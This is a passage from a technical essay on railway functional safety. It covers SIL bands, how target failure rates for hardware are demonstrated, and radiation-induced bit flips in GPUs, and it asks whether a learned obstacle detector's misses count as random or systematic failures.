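| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, but they are not interchangeable. A cut-out that fails at a rate of λ per hour and is tested every T hours is out of order about λ × T/2 of the time. With 2 × 10^-7 failures per hour and a yearly test, the probability of failure on demand is about 9 × 10^-4, which is in the SIL 3 band, while the hourly rate is in the SIL 2 band. Monthly tests would lower the probability to about 7 × 10^-5, which is in the SIL 4 band.

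Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for railway projects, therefore warns that a SIL is meaningless or even dangerous if nobody states whether the function works continuously or on demand. In obstacle detection, for example, the safe.trAIn project's target of one missed obstacle in a hundred would fall in the SIL 1 band of the demand scale, whereas the freight train's rate of 10^-7 per hour is SIL 2 on the hourly scale.

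The two measures are easy to mix up, and IEC lists this as a common mistake. Redmill's paper contains an example, in which a plant fails dangerously at 10^-2 per hour and the tolerable rate is 10^-9 per hour. Redmill concludes that the protection system may have 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, which he equates with SIL 2. But dividing the tolerable rate by the plant's failure rate gives a probability of failure per demand, here one in ten million, rather than a rate per hour. This plant also needs protection about 88 times a year, which is far too often to use the per-demand SIL scale. If the protection system fails and nobody notices before the next demand, an accident follows, so the system's own failure rate has to be about 10^-9 per hour, or SIL 4. Redmill's 10^-7 per hour would be enough only if someone found each fault and made the plant safe within about an hour.

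Cozzarin and colleagues guard against this error. They express a barrier's effect as a risk reduction factor, the inverse of its probability of failure on demand. A barrier with a factor of 100 reduces the rate of dangerous events from 10^-5 to 10^-7 per hour. If the events a barrier must stop occur more often than 10^-4 per hour, or about once a year, they treat the barrier's own failure as the starting point and give it a target failure rate per hour.

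Both scales count failures to perform as required, so they are of little use if the requirement is too weak. Fowler and Graebner (2023) argue in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* that engineers should first ask how far a safety function would reduce the risk if it never failed, and then subtract the effect of failures. A detector that always reports obstacles too late reduces the risk very little, however reliable it is. Fowler and Graebner think railway practice has paid too little attention to this question, and they have found no evidence for CENELEC's statement that suppliers who follow the railway standards need not separately demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508.

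### What a SIL does not prove

Following the measures prescribed for SIL 4 does not prove that software fails dangerously less than once in 10^8 hours, even though the table lists SIL 4 beside rates below 10^-8 per hour.

Redmill's main criticism of how people use SILs is that a team can follow all the measures for a level without reaching its target. Experts chose the measures, he argues, by judging how much care each level deserves. Even if the team did reach the target, nobody could demonstrate it by testing the software for a practical length of time. Abbott Risk Consulting adds that a system developed to SIL 2 may perform as well as expected of SIL 4, and that the reverse can also happen.

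Bishop goes further and finds no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to a failure rate. To make a link, he uses a worst-case formula. Suppose developers test software for T hours under realistic conditions and remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures often will probably show itself during the test, and one that almost never does so hardly matters afterwards. The worst fault is in between, with one expected failure in T hours. If N faults were present at the start of the test, the failure rate afterwards is at most

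λ ≤ N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

Bishop applied this formula to a real program of 200,000 lines from a SIL 1 development. Its developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained before 1,060 hours of final testing. The formula then guarantees only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so it may well have been better than the worst case, but 3,000 hours was far too short to show that it met SIL 1. By the same formula, to claim SIL 4 after 10,000 hours of testing, developers would need to be about 99.97% sure that no dangerous fault remained. Bishop also notes that the number of faults tends to grow with program length, so the same techniques cannot deliver the same failure rate for a small program and a huge one.

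*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) mentions another weakness. EN 50128, the railway software standard of the time, prescribed the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. Software developers therefore did the same work for both levels in each pair, although the tolerable rates differ by a factor of ten.

The standards committees reply that they never promised a failure rate for software. According to a passage of EN 50126 that Short quotes, only random failures count towards the TFFR, as with the European design targets. CENELEC's 2001 report adds that SILs exist to balance the effort against random failures with the effort against systematic ones. It would make little sense to run carelessly written software on extremely reliable processors.

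This rebuts the criticism that the table makes a false prediction, but it does not establish how often the software will fail. Short, a retired signalling engineer, accepts that nobody can calculate the rate of systematic failures in advance, but argues that users can reasonably expect the finished system to stay within the target. If design errors cause dangerous failures more often than the TFFR allows, the railway does not get the safety it asked for, regardless of which failures the calculation included.

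Short therefore estimated the rate from experience. Using published sales figures, he counted about 710 million operating hours for four types of interlocking and the on-board units of the European Train Control System, all claimed to meet SIL 4. He knew of no accident caused by a dangerous failure of such equipment. Since zero accidents cannot prove a rate of zero, he assumed one accident, which gives a rate of about 1.4 × 10^-9 per hour. However, most dangerous failures do not cause an accident. About one in 500 potentially dangerous cases of British trains passing signals at danger led to an accident, so Short assumed between 100 and 1,000 dangerous failures for every accident. This gives 10^-7 to 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, the band for SIL 2.

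This does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs badly, because the one accident never happened and the ratio comes from a different kind of event. Short also had no figures for many types of equipment. When he added plausible numbers for interlockings, axle counters and trackside units, the estimate fell to about 10^-8 per hour, on the edge of the SIL 4 band, but he calls this a conjecture. Suppliers and railways keep records of dangerous failures that could give a better estimate, but rarely publish them.

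## How is the target shown to be met by the electronic hardware?

Before equipment enters service, its supplier has to calculate how often the hardware is likely to fail dangerously. The calculation starts with the failure rates of single components and ends with a residual rate, which covers only the dangerous failures that the equipment does not detect in time. The hardware meets its target if this rate is no higher than the TFFR.

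### From component failures to a residual rate

Engineers take the failure rate of each component from field data or from a handbook. Field data are better if the supplier has many of the same parts in similar service. For other parts, Gabler and Hiremath list the usual handbooks and databases, including an American military handbook from 1991, a telecommunications guide from Telcordia and the standard IEC 61709. A handbook typically gives a basic rate for each type of part and factors that adjust it for temperature, voltage and surroundings, since a capacitor in a hot, vibrating locomotive fails more often than one in an office.

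The engineers then carry out a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to the output of the function. On the freight train, they would class a broken camera cable as a safe failure if the computer brakes when the image disappears. A faulty memory chip that makes the camera repeat its last good image would be a dangerous failure. CENELEC's draft of EN 50129 defines a family of steady electrical faults that includes lines stuck at one value, open connections and short circuits between any two pins of an integrated circuit.

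Diagnostics are built-in tests that look for failures while the equipment runs. For example, the computer can check that each new image has a new time stamp. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these tests detect, so:

residual rate = total failure rate × dangerous share × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

If the hardware fails 10^-6 times per hour, half of the failures are dangerous and the diagnostics detect 99% of those, the residual rate is 10^-6 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 × 10^-9 per hour, a twentieth of the freight train's target. The table shows how four groups of parts could produce this result, using invented numbers in failures per billion hours (FIT, or "failures in time").

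| Parts | All failures | Dangerous failures | Diagnostic coverage | Residual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and cable | 400 | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Memory | 250 | 200 | 99.75% | 0.5 |
| Processor | 200 | 150 | 98% | 3 |
| Power supply | 150 | 50 | 99% | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 99% | 5 |

The processor causes a fifth of all failures but three fifths of the residual ones, because its diagnostics are the weakest. Diagnostic coverage also has a large effect on the total residual rate, which would be 5 × 10^-8 per hour at 90% coverage and 2 × 10^-7, twice the target, at 60%. Using components that fail half as often would only halve the residual rate.

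The supplier therefore needs good evidence for the coverage figure. One way to get it is to inject faults and count how many the diagnostics detect. If a team picks the faults at random, weighted by how often each occurs in service, it needs about 300 detections without a miss to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%.

Detection also has to come early enough for the system to reach a safe state before the failure does harm. At 120 km/h, a train travels 3.3 metres between tests that run every tenth of a second, but 120 km between hourly tests. UNISIG therefore gives a detection time with most of its tolerable failure rates for the train interface, and requires periodic self-tests that detect failures within that time. If the on-board train control equipment cannot run a test, the vehicle has to do so, and if the vehicle cannot, the operator has to provide for it.

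### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each component's failure rate as constant, but electronics tend to fail more often when new, because of manufacturing flaws, and again when they wear out. Suppliers can run new units under stress to find and remove the weak ones, and specify when the railway must replace ageing parts. Between those periods, a constant rate is a fair approximation as long as the conditions in service match those on which the failure data are based.

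The calculation also assumes that parts fail independently. This matters little for the sum, since adding the rates of parts that tend to fail together can only overstate the total rate. It matters much more for the diagnostics, because a test can't detect a failure that also disables the test. If a processor checks itself, a fault in its control logic may skip the check or make it pass every time. Designers often add a watchdog, a separate timer that forces a safe state unless the processor sends it the right signal on time. The watchdog also has to be tested, because it can fail unnoticed.

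### Two channels, three channels and fast self-tests

Designers can achieve high coverage by computing the same result more than once. In a two-out-of-two system, two computers process the same input, and a comparator lets the train continue only if both report a clear track. Any difference triggers the brakes. The comparison detects almost any random fault that changes one computer's output, even one that nobody anticipated in the FMEA.

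The comparison doesn't detect faults in a camera that both computers share, faults that change both outputs in the same way, or faults that haven't changed an output yet. For example, a damaged memory cell that matters only for night images could stay hidden all day, and the formula for two coinciding failures must then use that longer detection time. A two-out-of-two system also stops the train more often than a single computer would, because a fault in either channel is enough to stop it.

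A two-out-of-three system adds a third computer and uses the majority output. If one output differs, the system excludes that computer and the other two continue as a two-out-of-two pair, so a single fault does not stop the train. A fault in the voter, which compares the three outputs, could defeat all of them, so the voter needs its own safeguards.

Reactive fail-safety needs only one computer, but its tests must detect a dangerous fault quickly enough to force a safe state before the fault does harm. The computer might calculate each result twice in different ways, or attach check codes to its data. These tests detect only the kinds of fault their designers anticipated.

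UNISIG's limits for the emergency brake show how much redundancy can lower the failure rate. In one permitted design, the on-board equipment sends two independent brake signals. Each may wrongly take the value "not commanded" up to 3 × 10^-6 times per hour, which on its own would only reach the SIL 1 band. If either signal alone can apply the brakes, and with the usual detection time of 48 hours, both would be in a failed state at the same time about 8.6 × 10^-10 times per hour.

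### Bit flips in graphics processors

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) or specialised accelerators, which perform thousands of calculations in parallel. The only chips fast enough for deep neural networks are commercial ones not designed specifically for safety-critical use, according to *Improving AI reliability for space and safety critical applications*, a page from the British research centre ISIS Neutron and Muon Source.

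These chips wear out, but they also suffer brief disturbances. Cosmic radiation produces neutrons that reach the ground, and a neutron that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit or upset a calculation without damaging the chip. If the flipped bit is in an intermediate value, it affects only the current image, and the camera delivers another a moment later. But if it is in one of the network's parameters, it can affect every image until the computer reloads the parameters.

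A fault may have no effect, or it may crash the program, which a watchdog can detect. The dangerous outcome is silent data corruption, in which the program keeps running and delivers a wrong result with no warning. Even then, the network's final answer may be right, because a small numerical error inside the network often doesn't change it. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) therefore counts small numerical offsets separately from changed classifications.

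Many GPUs protect their memories with an error-correcting code that can repair one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two. The code doesn't protect the circuits that schedule and perform the arithmetic. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed GPUs running several networks to neutron beams. With the code on, 21% of the silent corruptions (wrong outputs with no error reported) in a 16-bit version of the object detector YOLOv3 changed what it detected, as did 27% in a 32-bit version. For three other networks on an older GPU, the code removed between 14% and 22% of all silent corruptions but did not reduce the harmful ones.

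The same team also injected faults in software. A realistic mixture of faults gave results close to those from the beam, but single flipped bits underestimated the harmful share by a factor of 3.5 for the 16-bit version and almost nine for the 32-bit one. A single neutron can upset the circuit that schedules 32 parallel calculations and so corrupt many numbers at once. *TreeFI* (2026) still assumes single-bit faults, but improves the method by accounting for how strongly the effect of a flip depends on the number that contains the bit.

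Permanent faults also tend to corrupt several bits. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck circuits in a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. Fewer than 40% of the nonzero corrupted values had a single flipped bit. About 28,000 runs ended in a hang or a hardware error report, and about 25,000 in silent corruption. Hangs and error reports therefore revealed only about 53% of the faults that had any effect, compared with the 99% in the worked example.

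Given that 53%, a supplier cannot assume that the chip's own checks reach 99% diagnostic coverage. The coverage for an obstacle detector could differ from 53%, because a fault that corrupts a small test program might leave a network's answer unchanged. Software that checks for impossible values, such as infinity, would add little, because these made up only 1% of the corrupted values.

In another kind of experiment, researchers look for the bits that do the most harm when flipped. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system for parameter bits whose corruption would cause hazards such as unintended acceleration. Their method found about 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best alternative. Designers can use such a search to decide which parameters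 to protect, but they can't derive a failure rate from it, because radiation flips bits at random.

### From a neutron beam to an hourly rate

A neutron beam delivers many years of natural exposure in a few hours. Researchers count the errors and divide by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre. They then multiply by the natural rate, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level, to estimate the errors per hour in normal use.

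In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) tested two image classifiers, ViT and Swin, on three GPUs with error correction switched on. For randomly chosen images, their measurements imply about 7 × 10^-10 changed classifications per hour at sea level for ViT and 1.9 × 10^-9 for Swin. For images classified correctly but with very low confidence, the average was 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour.

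All three rates are below the freight train's 10^-7, but they are rough. Each test delivered on average as many neutrons as the GPU would receive in about 290,000 years at sea level, but a typical test with random images would have produced only about two to five changed classifications. The rates also leave out upsets in the main memory, because the researchers aimed the beam only at the GPU's core.

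Confidence matters for the train because a network is likely to classify an image such as a half-hidden tree in fog with little confidence. When Ahmadilivani and colleagues corrupted values inside the networks in software, on average 4.5% of the faults changed ViT's classification and 2.7% changed Swin's. For the images classified with the least confidence, the share was above 50% for both networks. The dangerous share of hardware failures therefore depends on what the cameras film as well as on the chip, and a test with random images can greatly underestimate it.

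*Assessment of Radiation Induced Soft Error* (2024) tested object detection for unmanned boats, which is closer to the freight train. Silent corruption caused 77 failures, including missed objects and reports of nonexistent objects. The better of two software arrangements had 34.3 silent corruptions per billion hours at sea level and 308.6 at Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes, where there is less atmosphere to absorb neutrons.

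These rates are 3.4 × 10^-8 and 3.1 × 10^-7 per hour. If every corruption made the software miss an obstacle, the failure rate from radiation would be a third of the freight train's target at sea level and three times the target on a railway as high as the lake. The real share of corruptions that do this is probably much smaller, but the supplier would have to measure it. The failure rate varies with altitude, so a supplier who treats it as constant has to choose a value that covers the highest part of the line.

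Changing the network can also alter the rate. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* describes beam tests on a small accelerator chip in which larger networks had more output errors. A supplier who installs a larger network on the same hardware therefore can't simply reuse the old rate.

### Missing failure data

A handbook from 1991 has no entry for a modern GPU, and published measurements often omit the absolute error rates a supplier needs. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give only relative error rates, to avoid revealing business-sensitive information. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) also gives only relative rates, from tests on a single GPU.

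Field data do not yet show that the hardware meets the target. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers errors in 1,168 GPUs of three types over two and a half years. Even if all of them ran continuously, they would have run for only about 26 million hours in total. If none had failed dangerously in that time, a supplier could claim with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate was below about 1.2 × 10^-7 per hour, which is slightly above the freight train's target. The GPUs were also in a computing cluster, where conditions are much gentler than on a locomotive.

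Analysing the chip's design instead is difficult too. A chip with 2,500 pins has about three million pairs of pins that could short together, as well as billions of transistors inside. Simulations help, but their results can disagree widely. Ahmadilivani and colleagues used four methods to estimate how often a fault in a small matrix-multiplying unit would corrupt its output. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, the estimates were 5%, 33%, 64% and 87%, partly because each method represented different parts of the circuit. If a supplier used these figures as the share of faults that are dangerous, the highest would give a residual rate 16 times that given by the lowest.

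Shared circuits and memories are another problem because one fault in them can corrupt many results. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, a fault in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. Two copies of a network on the same GPU may read their parameters from the same memory, so the supplier can't treat them as independent channels. A checksum over the stored parameters can reveal a flipped bit, but the computer has to read the whole memory to calculate it, so detection takes longer if the memory is large.

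### Why healthy channels can disagree

The supplier can compare the outputs of two separate GPUs, but the outputs may differ even when nothing has failed. Networks often calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 plus 1 is still 100,000,000, because there is no room for the last digit. If the computer then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1.

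A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units. Different types of GPU may add the parts in different orders and round differently. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues note that the matrix units on one of their GPUs round towards zero, while its ordinary arithmetic rounds to the nearest value.

If the comparator requires identical numbers, these differences will stop the train when nothing is wrong. If it allows a small tolerance, it will miss any fault whose effect is smaller than that tolerance. Such a fault is usually harmless, but not when the network is close to changing its answer. Suppose the network reports an obstacle when its score exceeds 0.5. One healthy channel might score a distant tree at 0.501 and the other at 0.499, so only the first reports an obstacle. The safe response is to brake if either channel reports one, but this causes more unnecessary stops.

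The supplier can make exact comparison possible again by using identical chips and software in both channels and fixing the order of the calculations, but a design flaw in the chip would then affect both channels. Integer arithmetic also helps, because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check for networks that use 8-bit integers. In a test on a real GPU, the check repaired 59 injected faults exactly and recomputed the result for one more, and no wrong repair went unnoticed. Sixty successes support a coverage of only about 95%, not 99%. Such a check could still be attractive because, according to Tung and colleagues, detecting silent corruption by duplication takes twice the computation, and correcting it with three channels takes three times.

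With enough test data, a supplier can calculate a valid rate for hardware faults in the obstacle detector, including those that corrupt the network's parameters. Gabler and Hiremath likewise think that THRs and TFFRs may remain relevant to AI because it still runs on hardware. But the calculation leaves out every error that the network makes on intact hardware, so the result of 5 × 10^-9 per hour would be the same no matter how often the network missed a tree. Neither self-tests nor a second channel with the same parameters will reveal such errors.

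## Is a learned model's error a random failure or a systematic one?

The railway standards treat every software failure as systematic and rely on the development measures for each SIL to prevent such failures. They do not require a calculated failure rate for software, and Abbott Risk Consulting points out that EN 50128 contains no method for estimating one. The supplier therefore reports the hardware's failure rate alongside the software's SIL.

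An engineer who wants a single figure for the whole system still needs a failure rate for the software. Some railway projects use the highest rate in the SIL's band, which is 10^-6 per hour for SIL 2. The standard does not support this, but Abbott Risk Consulting considers it reasonable if test results back it up. If software developed to SIL 2 routinely failed more often than that, there would be good reason to question the prescribed measures.

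Engineers can also set the software's failure probability to zero in the fault tree. This leaves software out of the calculation without implying that it never fails. But the result is absurd if the software protects against another cause of the hazard. On the freight train, the hazard arises when a tree lies on the track and the software misses it, so setting the probability of a miss to zero makes the calculated hazard rate zero regardless of how often trees fall on the track.

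Abbott Risk Consulting accepts a directly measured failure rate for software that is already in service. The supplier must have complete failure records and the total operating time, and the version and pattern of use must stay much the same. So even conventional software can have a failure rate, although nobody can calculate it from component data.

### Random trees and a fixed program

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. It can still fail at random times, because the inputs that trigger its failures can arrive at random times.

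The faulty routine discards every object lying on the track on a left-hand curve and never fails anywhere else. Suppose a freight train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours on average, and 5% of obstacles lie on left-hand curves. Nobody knows when the next obstacle will be on such a curve, but the average rate is 10^-4 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour.

The failure rate of a learned model has the same form:

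λ = d × p

Here d is the number of demands per hour, such as encounters with obstacles, and p is the probability of a dangerous error per demand. Both depend on the operating profile, which is how often different inputs and conditions occur in service. For the freight train, the profile would describe how many obstacles the train meets, what they are, and the light and weather. If the train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours and the target is 10^-7 per hour, the network may miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000.

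If the network's parameters are fixed, p is a sum over everything the cameras might record during an encounter:

p = Σ w(x) × e(x)

In this formula, w(x) is the share of encounters that produce the recording x, and e(x) is 1 if the network misses the obstacle in that recording and 0 if it reports it. Once training ends, every e(x) is fixed, and only w(x) describes anything random. There are too many possible recordings to list, so the developers have to estimate p from a sample.

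### Is a neural network random?

A neural network with fixed parameters is usually deterministic, although many engineers, including Gabler and Hiremath, describe AI as non-deterministic. Braband and Schäbe (2022) likewise write in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen* that AI makes its decisions "with certain probabilities". Such a network may give an image a score of 0.93 for "obstacle", which looks like a probability, but it will give the same image 0.93 every time.

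A learned model does not always give the same output for the same input. Some models draw random numbers while they run, and parallel processors can round differently if the order of their additions varies. If a model combines several images over time, its output also depends on the earlier images, so the input has to include them. A model that keeps learning in service can change its output from one month to the next.

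Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues make a better case for randomness in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Writing for a French working group whose members include Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF, they argue that learned models have both systematic and random errors. One of their reasons is that training is sensitive to chance. If the developers had collected slightly different photographs, they would have got a slightly different network that missed different trees. Chance does affect which network training produces, but its role ends there, and every train then runs that same network with the same errors.

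Their definition of a random error suggests a stronger argument. They call an error random if repeated measurements of the same thing give different values. Two photographs of the same tree differ because the light shifts and the camera adds noise, so the network may report the tree in one and miss it in the other. Its errors are therefore repeatable for a given image but can look random across photographs of the same tree. Whether an error "recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur" depends on how precisely one describes the conditions.

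The value of p is also uncertain, because the developers have seen only a sample of encounters. The statement "p is 0.001" can describe how often the network misses an obstacle in the long run, one time in 1,000, or how strongly an engineer believes it will miss the next one. Delseny and colleagues want the intended meaning stated in every safety analysis. They prefer the second meaning for rare events, which happen too seldom for anyone to count.

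### Which errors count towards the limit?

The classification matters because it decides whether the network's misses count towards the TFFR. Engineers have given five different answers.

The least disruptive answer is to keep the existing targets and apply them only to the hardware. Gabler and Hiremath start from this view but do not think it is enough, since the hardware's failure rate leaves out the network's own misses.

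Others class the errors as systematic. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a learned component, like any other software, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. This fits the standards' definition of a systematic failure well. Under the traditional approach, the developers would then have to follow the measures for the SIL but would not need to calculate a failure rate.

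That conclusion is harder to defend for a network than for a conventional program. A reviewer can find a "greater than" that should be "less than" in a faulty routine, but nobody can find out why a network missed a tree by reading its millions of parameters. Kläs and colleagues therefore accept that such errors are systematic but still set a numerical target. They argue that the standards limit failures of the whole safety function, and that systematic faults add to those failures whether or not anyone counts them. Learned components are likely to contain some of these faults, and developers have good methods for estimating how often service conditions will trigger them.

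### A share of the failure budget

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe proposed giving the model part of the budget for random dangerous failures. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. They split this probability of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the model, allowing 0.05 for each.

For the freight train, the proposal divides an hourly rate instead. The hardware in the earlier example uses 5 × 10^-9 of the permitted 10^-7 per hour, which leaves 9.5 × 10^-8 for the network. If the train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the network is allowed to miss about one obstacle in 1,050. An equal division would allow it to miss only one in 2,000, although the hardware does not need half of the permitted rate.

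Braband and Schäbe illustrate the algorithm's share with a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. The measurements for each kind of object scatter around an average in a bell curve, and the program compares each new measurement with a fixed threshold. Some left objects produce a number beyond the threshold, so the program calls them right. The probability of this error is α. The developers also have to estimate the average and the spread of the measurements from a sample, and each estimate has a probability γ of being worse than its safety margin allows. The total is:

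α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

Half of the algorithm's share therefore covers objects with unusual measurements, and the other half covers the developers' imperfect knowledge. Even this simple case takes several pages of statistics and assumes that the developers know the shape of the curves, which they do not know for photographs of railway lines.

Under the standards, only random failures count towards the TFFR, so Braband and Schäbe attribute the errors to "a random behavior of the software itself". But the program in their example is deterministic, because the same measurement always gives the same answer. In their 2022 article, they acknowledge that an error that repeats on the same data could count as systematic.

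The budget does not depend on calling the network's errors random, because an OR gate adds the rates of all failures that can cause the hazard, random or systematic. This reasoning also applies to some conventional software. A hand-written program that detects obstacles by searching for sharp edges will also miss trees in fog, and its developers could measure how often. If the network's misses use up part of the TFFR, that program's misses should as well.

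Kläs and colleagues show that a realistic budget needs more entries. In their example, a car must stop at stop signs, and its recognition component may miss at most 0.2% of them. Some of that allowance goes to problems that ordinary testing does not reveal:

| Use of the allowance | Probability per stop sign |
|---|---|
| The car meets a sign under conditions outside the intended ones | 0.0005 |
| A person labelled the test image wrongly, which could hide a miss | 0.0010 |
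| Misses found in testing, including a margin for chance | 0.0005 |
| Total | 0.0020 |

With these illustrative inputs, only a quarter of the allowance remains for the errors that testing measures. The first row is deliberately pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the component misses every sign outside its intended conditions. Unplanned conditions can't be sampled representatively for testing, so the row's value comes partly from expert judgement. Adding it to a hardware rate therefore combines two numbers of very different quality.

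### A separate measure

Some engineers prefer a separate measure for the model's errors. In a 2019 talk, Putzer proposed a quantity called λAI, similar to a hazard rate. A related idea, associated with the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, is to treat uncertainty-related failures as a third category, alongside random and systematic ones.

Braband and Schäbe complain in both articles that Putzer did not define λAI precisely. This gap is serious because a supplier can't demonstrate a rate without knowing which events to count and under which conditions. The formula λ = d × p would define λAI if it came with a stated operating profile and a description of what counts as a dangerous error. But λAI would then be an ordinary rate of dangerous failures, and engineers could add it to the hardware's rate. The separate symbol would still be useful as a reminder that the number comes from different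 evidence and may change for different reasons.

Gabler and Hiremath prefer a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measured quantity with a threshold that people monitor to check whether a safety claim still holds. They discuss software that automatically asks the interlocking to set train routes. In a conventional version, the designers keep the rate of repeated unsafe requests caused by hardware failures below 10^-6 per hour. For a learned version, Gabler and Hiremath suggest an additional SPI of less than one unsafe command per 1,000 hours.

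The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one unsafe command is less serious than a series of them and the interlocking should reject it. Even so, a model that only just met this SPI could easily be the main source of unsafe commands. An advantage of an SPI is that the railway can keep checking it in service, but it does not replace the TFFR unless someone shows how the indicator relates to the hazard. Gabler and Hiremath want suppliers to link the two.

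### Is a missed tree a failure at all?

The car industry has another approach in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without any part breaking down, because the function as specified or built is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. On this view, a network that misses a tree in fog has an insufficiency. It works as its developers built it to, but that is not enough for that railway line in those conditions.

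The idea of insufficiency also covers equipment without a learned model, such as a conventional radar that cannot distinguish a person from a fence post. It encourages engineers to look for conditions missing from the specification, which they would never find through a calculation based on component failures.

The boundary between an insufficiency and a failure depends on the wording of the requirement. If the specification requires the system to report every obstacle in time to stop, each missed tree is a failure, but if it requires the system to report at least 999 obstacles out of 1,000, one miss in 1,000 is not. A supplier could then claim a TFFR of 10^-7 per hour without counting the misses. To prevent this, the railway has to either state that the limit includes misses on intact hardware, or set a second limit for them and make sure that the two together do not exceed the THR.

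### Winter, new lines and new cameras

Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. Handbooks provide factors for temperature and voltage, but none for snow on a camera image. In the table below, a hypothetical network's chance of a miss in any given kind of weather stays the same all year, and only the frequency of each kind changes.

| Conditions | Chance of a miss | Share of encounters over the year | Share of encounters in January |
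|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 45% |
| Clear night | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 35% |
| Fog or falling snow | 1 in 100 | 5% | 20% |
| **All encounters** | | **0.08% missed** | **0.24% missed** |

With one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the network misses an average of 8.2 × 10^-8 obstacles per hour over the year, which is within the freight train's target. In January, it misses 2.4 × 10^-7 per hour, more than twice the target. Storms might also bring down more trees in winter, so d could rise along with p. The railway therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to the yearly average or to every month. A yearly average may be acceptable for people who live beside the line, but less so for a crew that clears the track only in winter.

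The failure rate depends on the route as well as the season. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car whose network misses one obstacle in 1,000. The car would miss 0.06 obstacles per hour in a city, where it meets one every minute, and 0.001 per hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. A supplier who measured the rate in the countryside and sold the car in the city would understate it by a factor of 60. Replacing the camera, even with a better one, can also change the rate, because the network learned from images with the old camera's colours and sharpness.

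Braband and Schäbe require that the operating environment must not change. No railway can guarantee this for 30 years, because trees grow and people build houses beside the line. Kläs and colleagues make the more practical assumption that use outside the intended conditions becomes more common over time, and they estimate its probability for a particular date. In their budget for stop signs, doubling that probability from 0.0005 to 0.001 leaves no allowance for errors found in testing. The rate is then valid only until a certain date, after which the supplier needs new evidence even if the software has not changed.

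### The same errors on every train

A processor failure usually affects only one train, but an error in a learned model is present on every train that runs the model. A network that misses one grey trolley on the track will probably also miss others of the same type. Braband and Schäbe warn that one misclassified example near the boundary between two classes can mean that the model misclassifies a whole group of similar cases.

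Failures can therefore come in clusters. At 10^-7 per hour, a fleet of 500 freight trains has on average one dangerous failure of obstacle detection every five years. Hardware failures at this rate would normally be spread across the years and the fleet. A learned model with the same average rate could go 20 years without a miss and then have four in one week, after a contractor started leaving an unfamiliar type of trolley on the track. The operator could have learned little about the new trolley from the 20 years without a miss.

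Trains that run the same network also share any error in its estimated failure rate. If the true rate is 10^-6 per hour instead of 10^-7, every train is ten times as dangerous as the supplier believed, and the operator can expect two failures a year across the fleet. Buying more trains with the same network does not average out the error. A design flaw in a chip can also affect every train, but shared errors are the normal case for a learned model.

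Sharing a model has one advantage, which is that all the trains gather experience with it. A miss on one train is a warning for the whole fleet if somebody notices it. The experience can be combined only if the trains are alike and run in similar surroundings, as Braband and Schäbe also require. A year on a fenced line in the plains gives little evidence of how the model will perform on a forest line in the mountains.

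### Can a railway use a system with known errors?

Testing almost always reveals some inputs on which a network fails. Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may put such a system into service, knowing that it will probably fail again on the same or similar data. They consider three possibilities.

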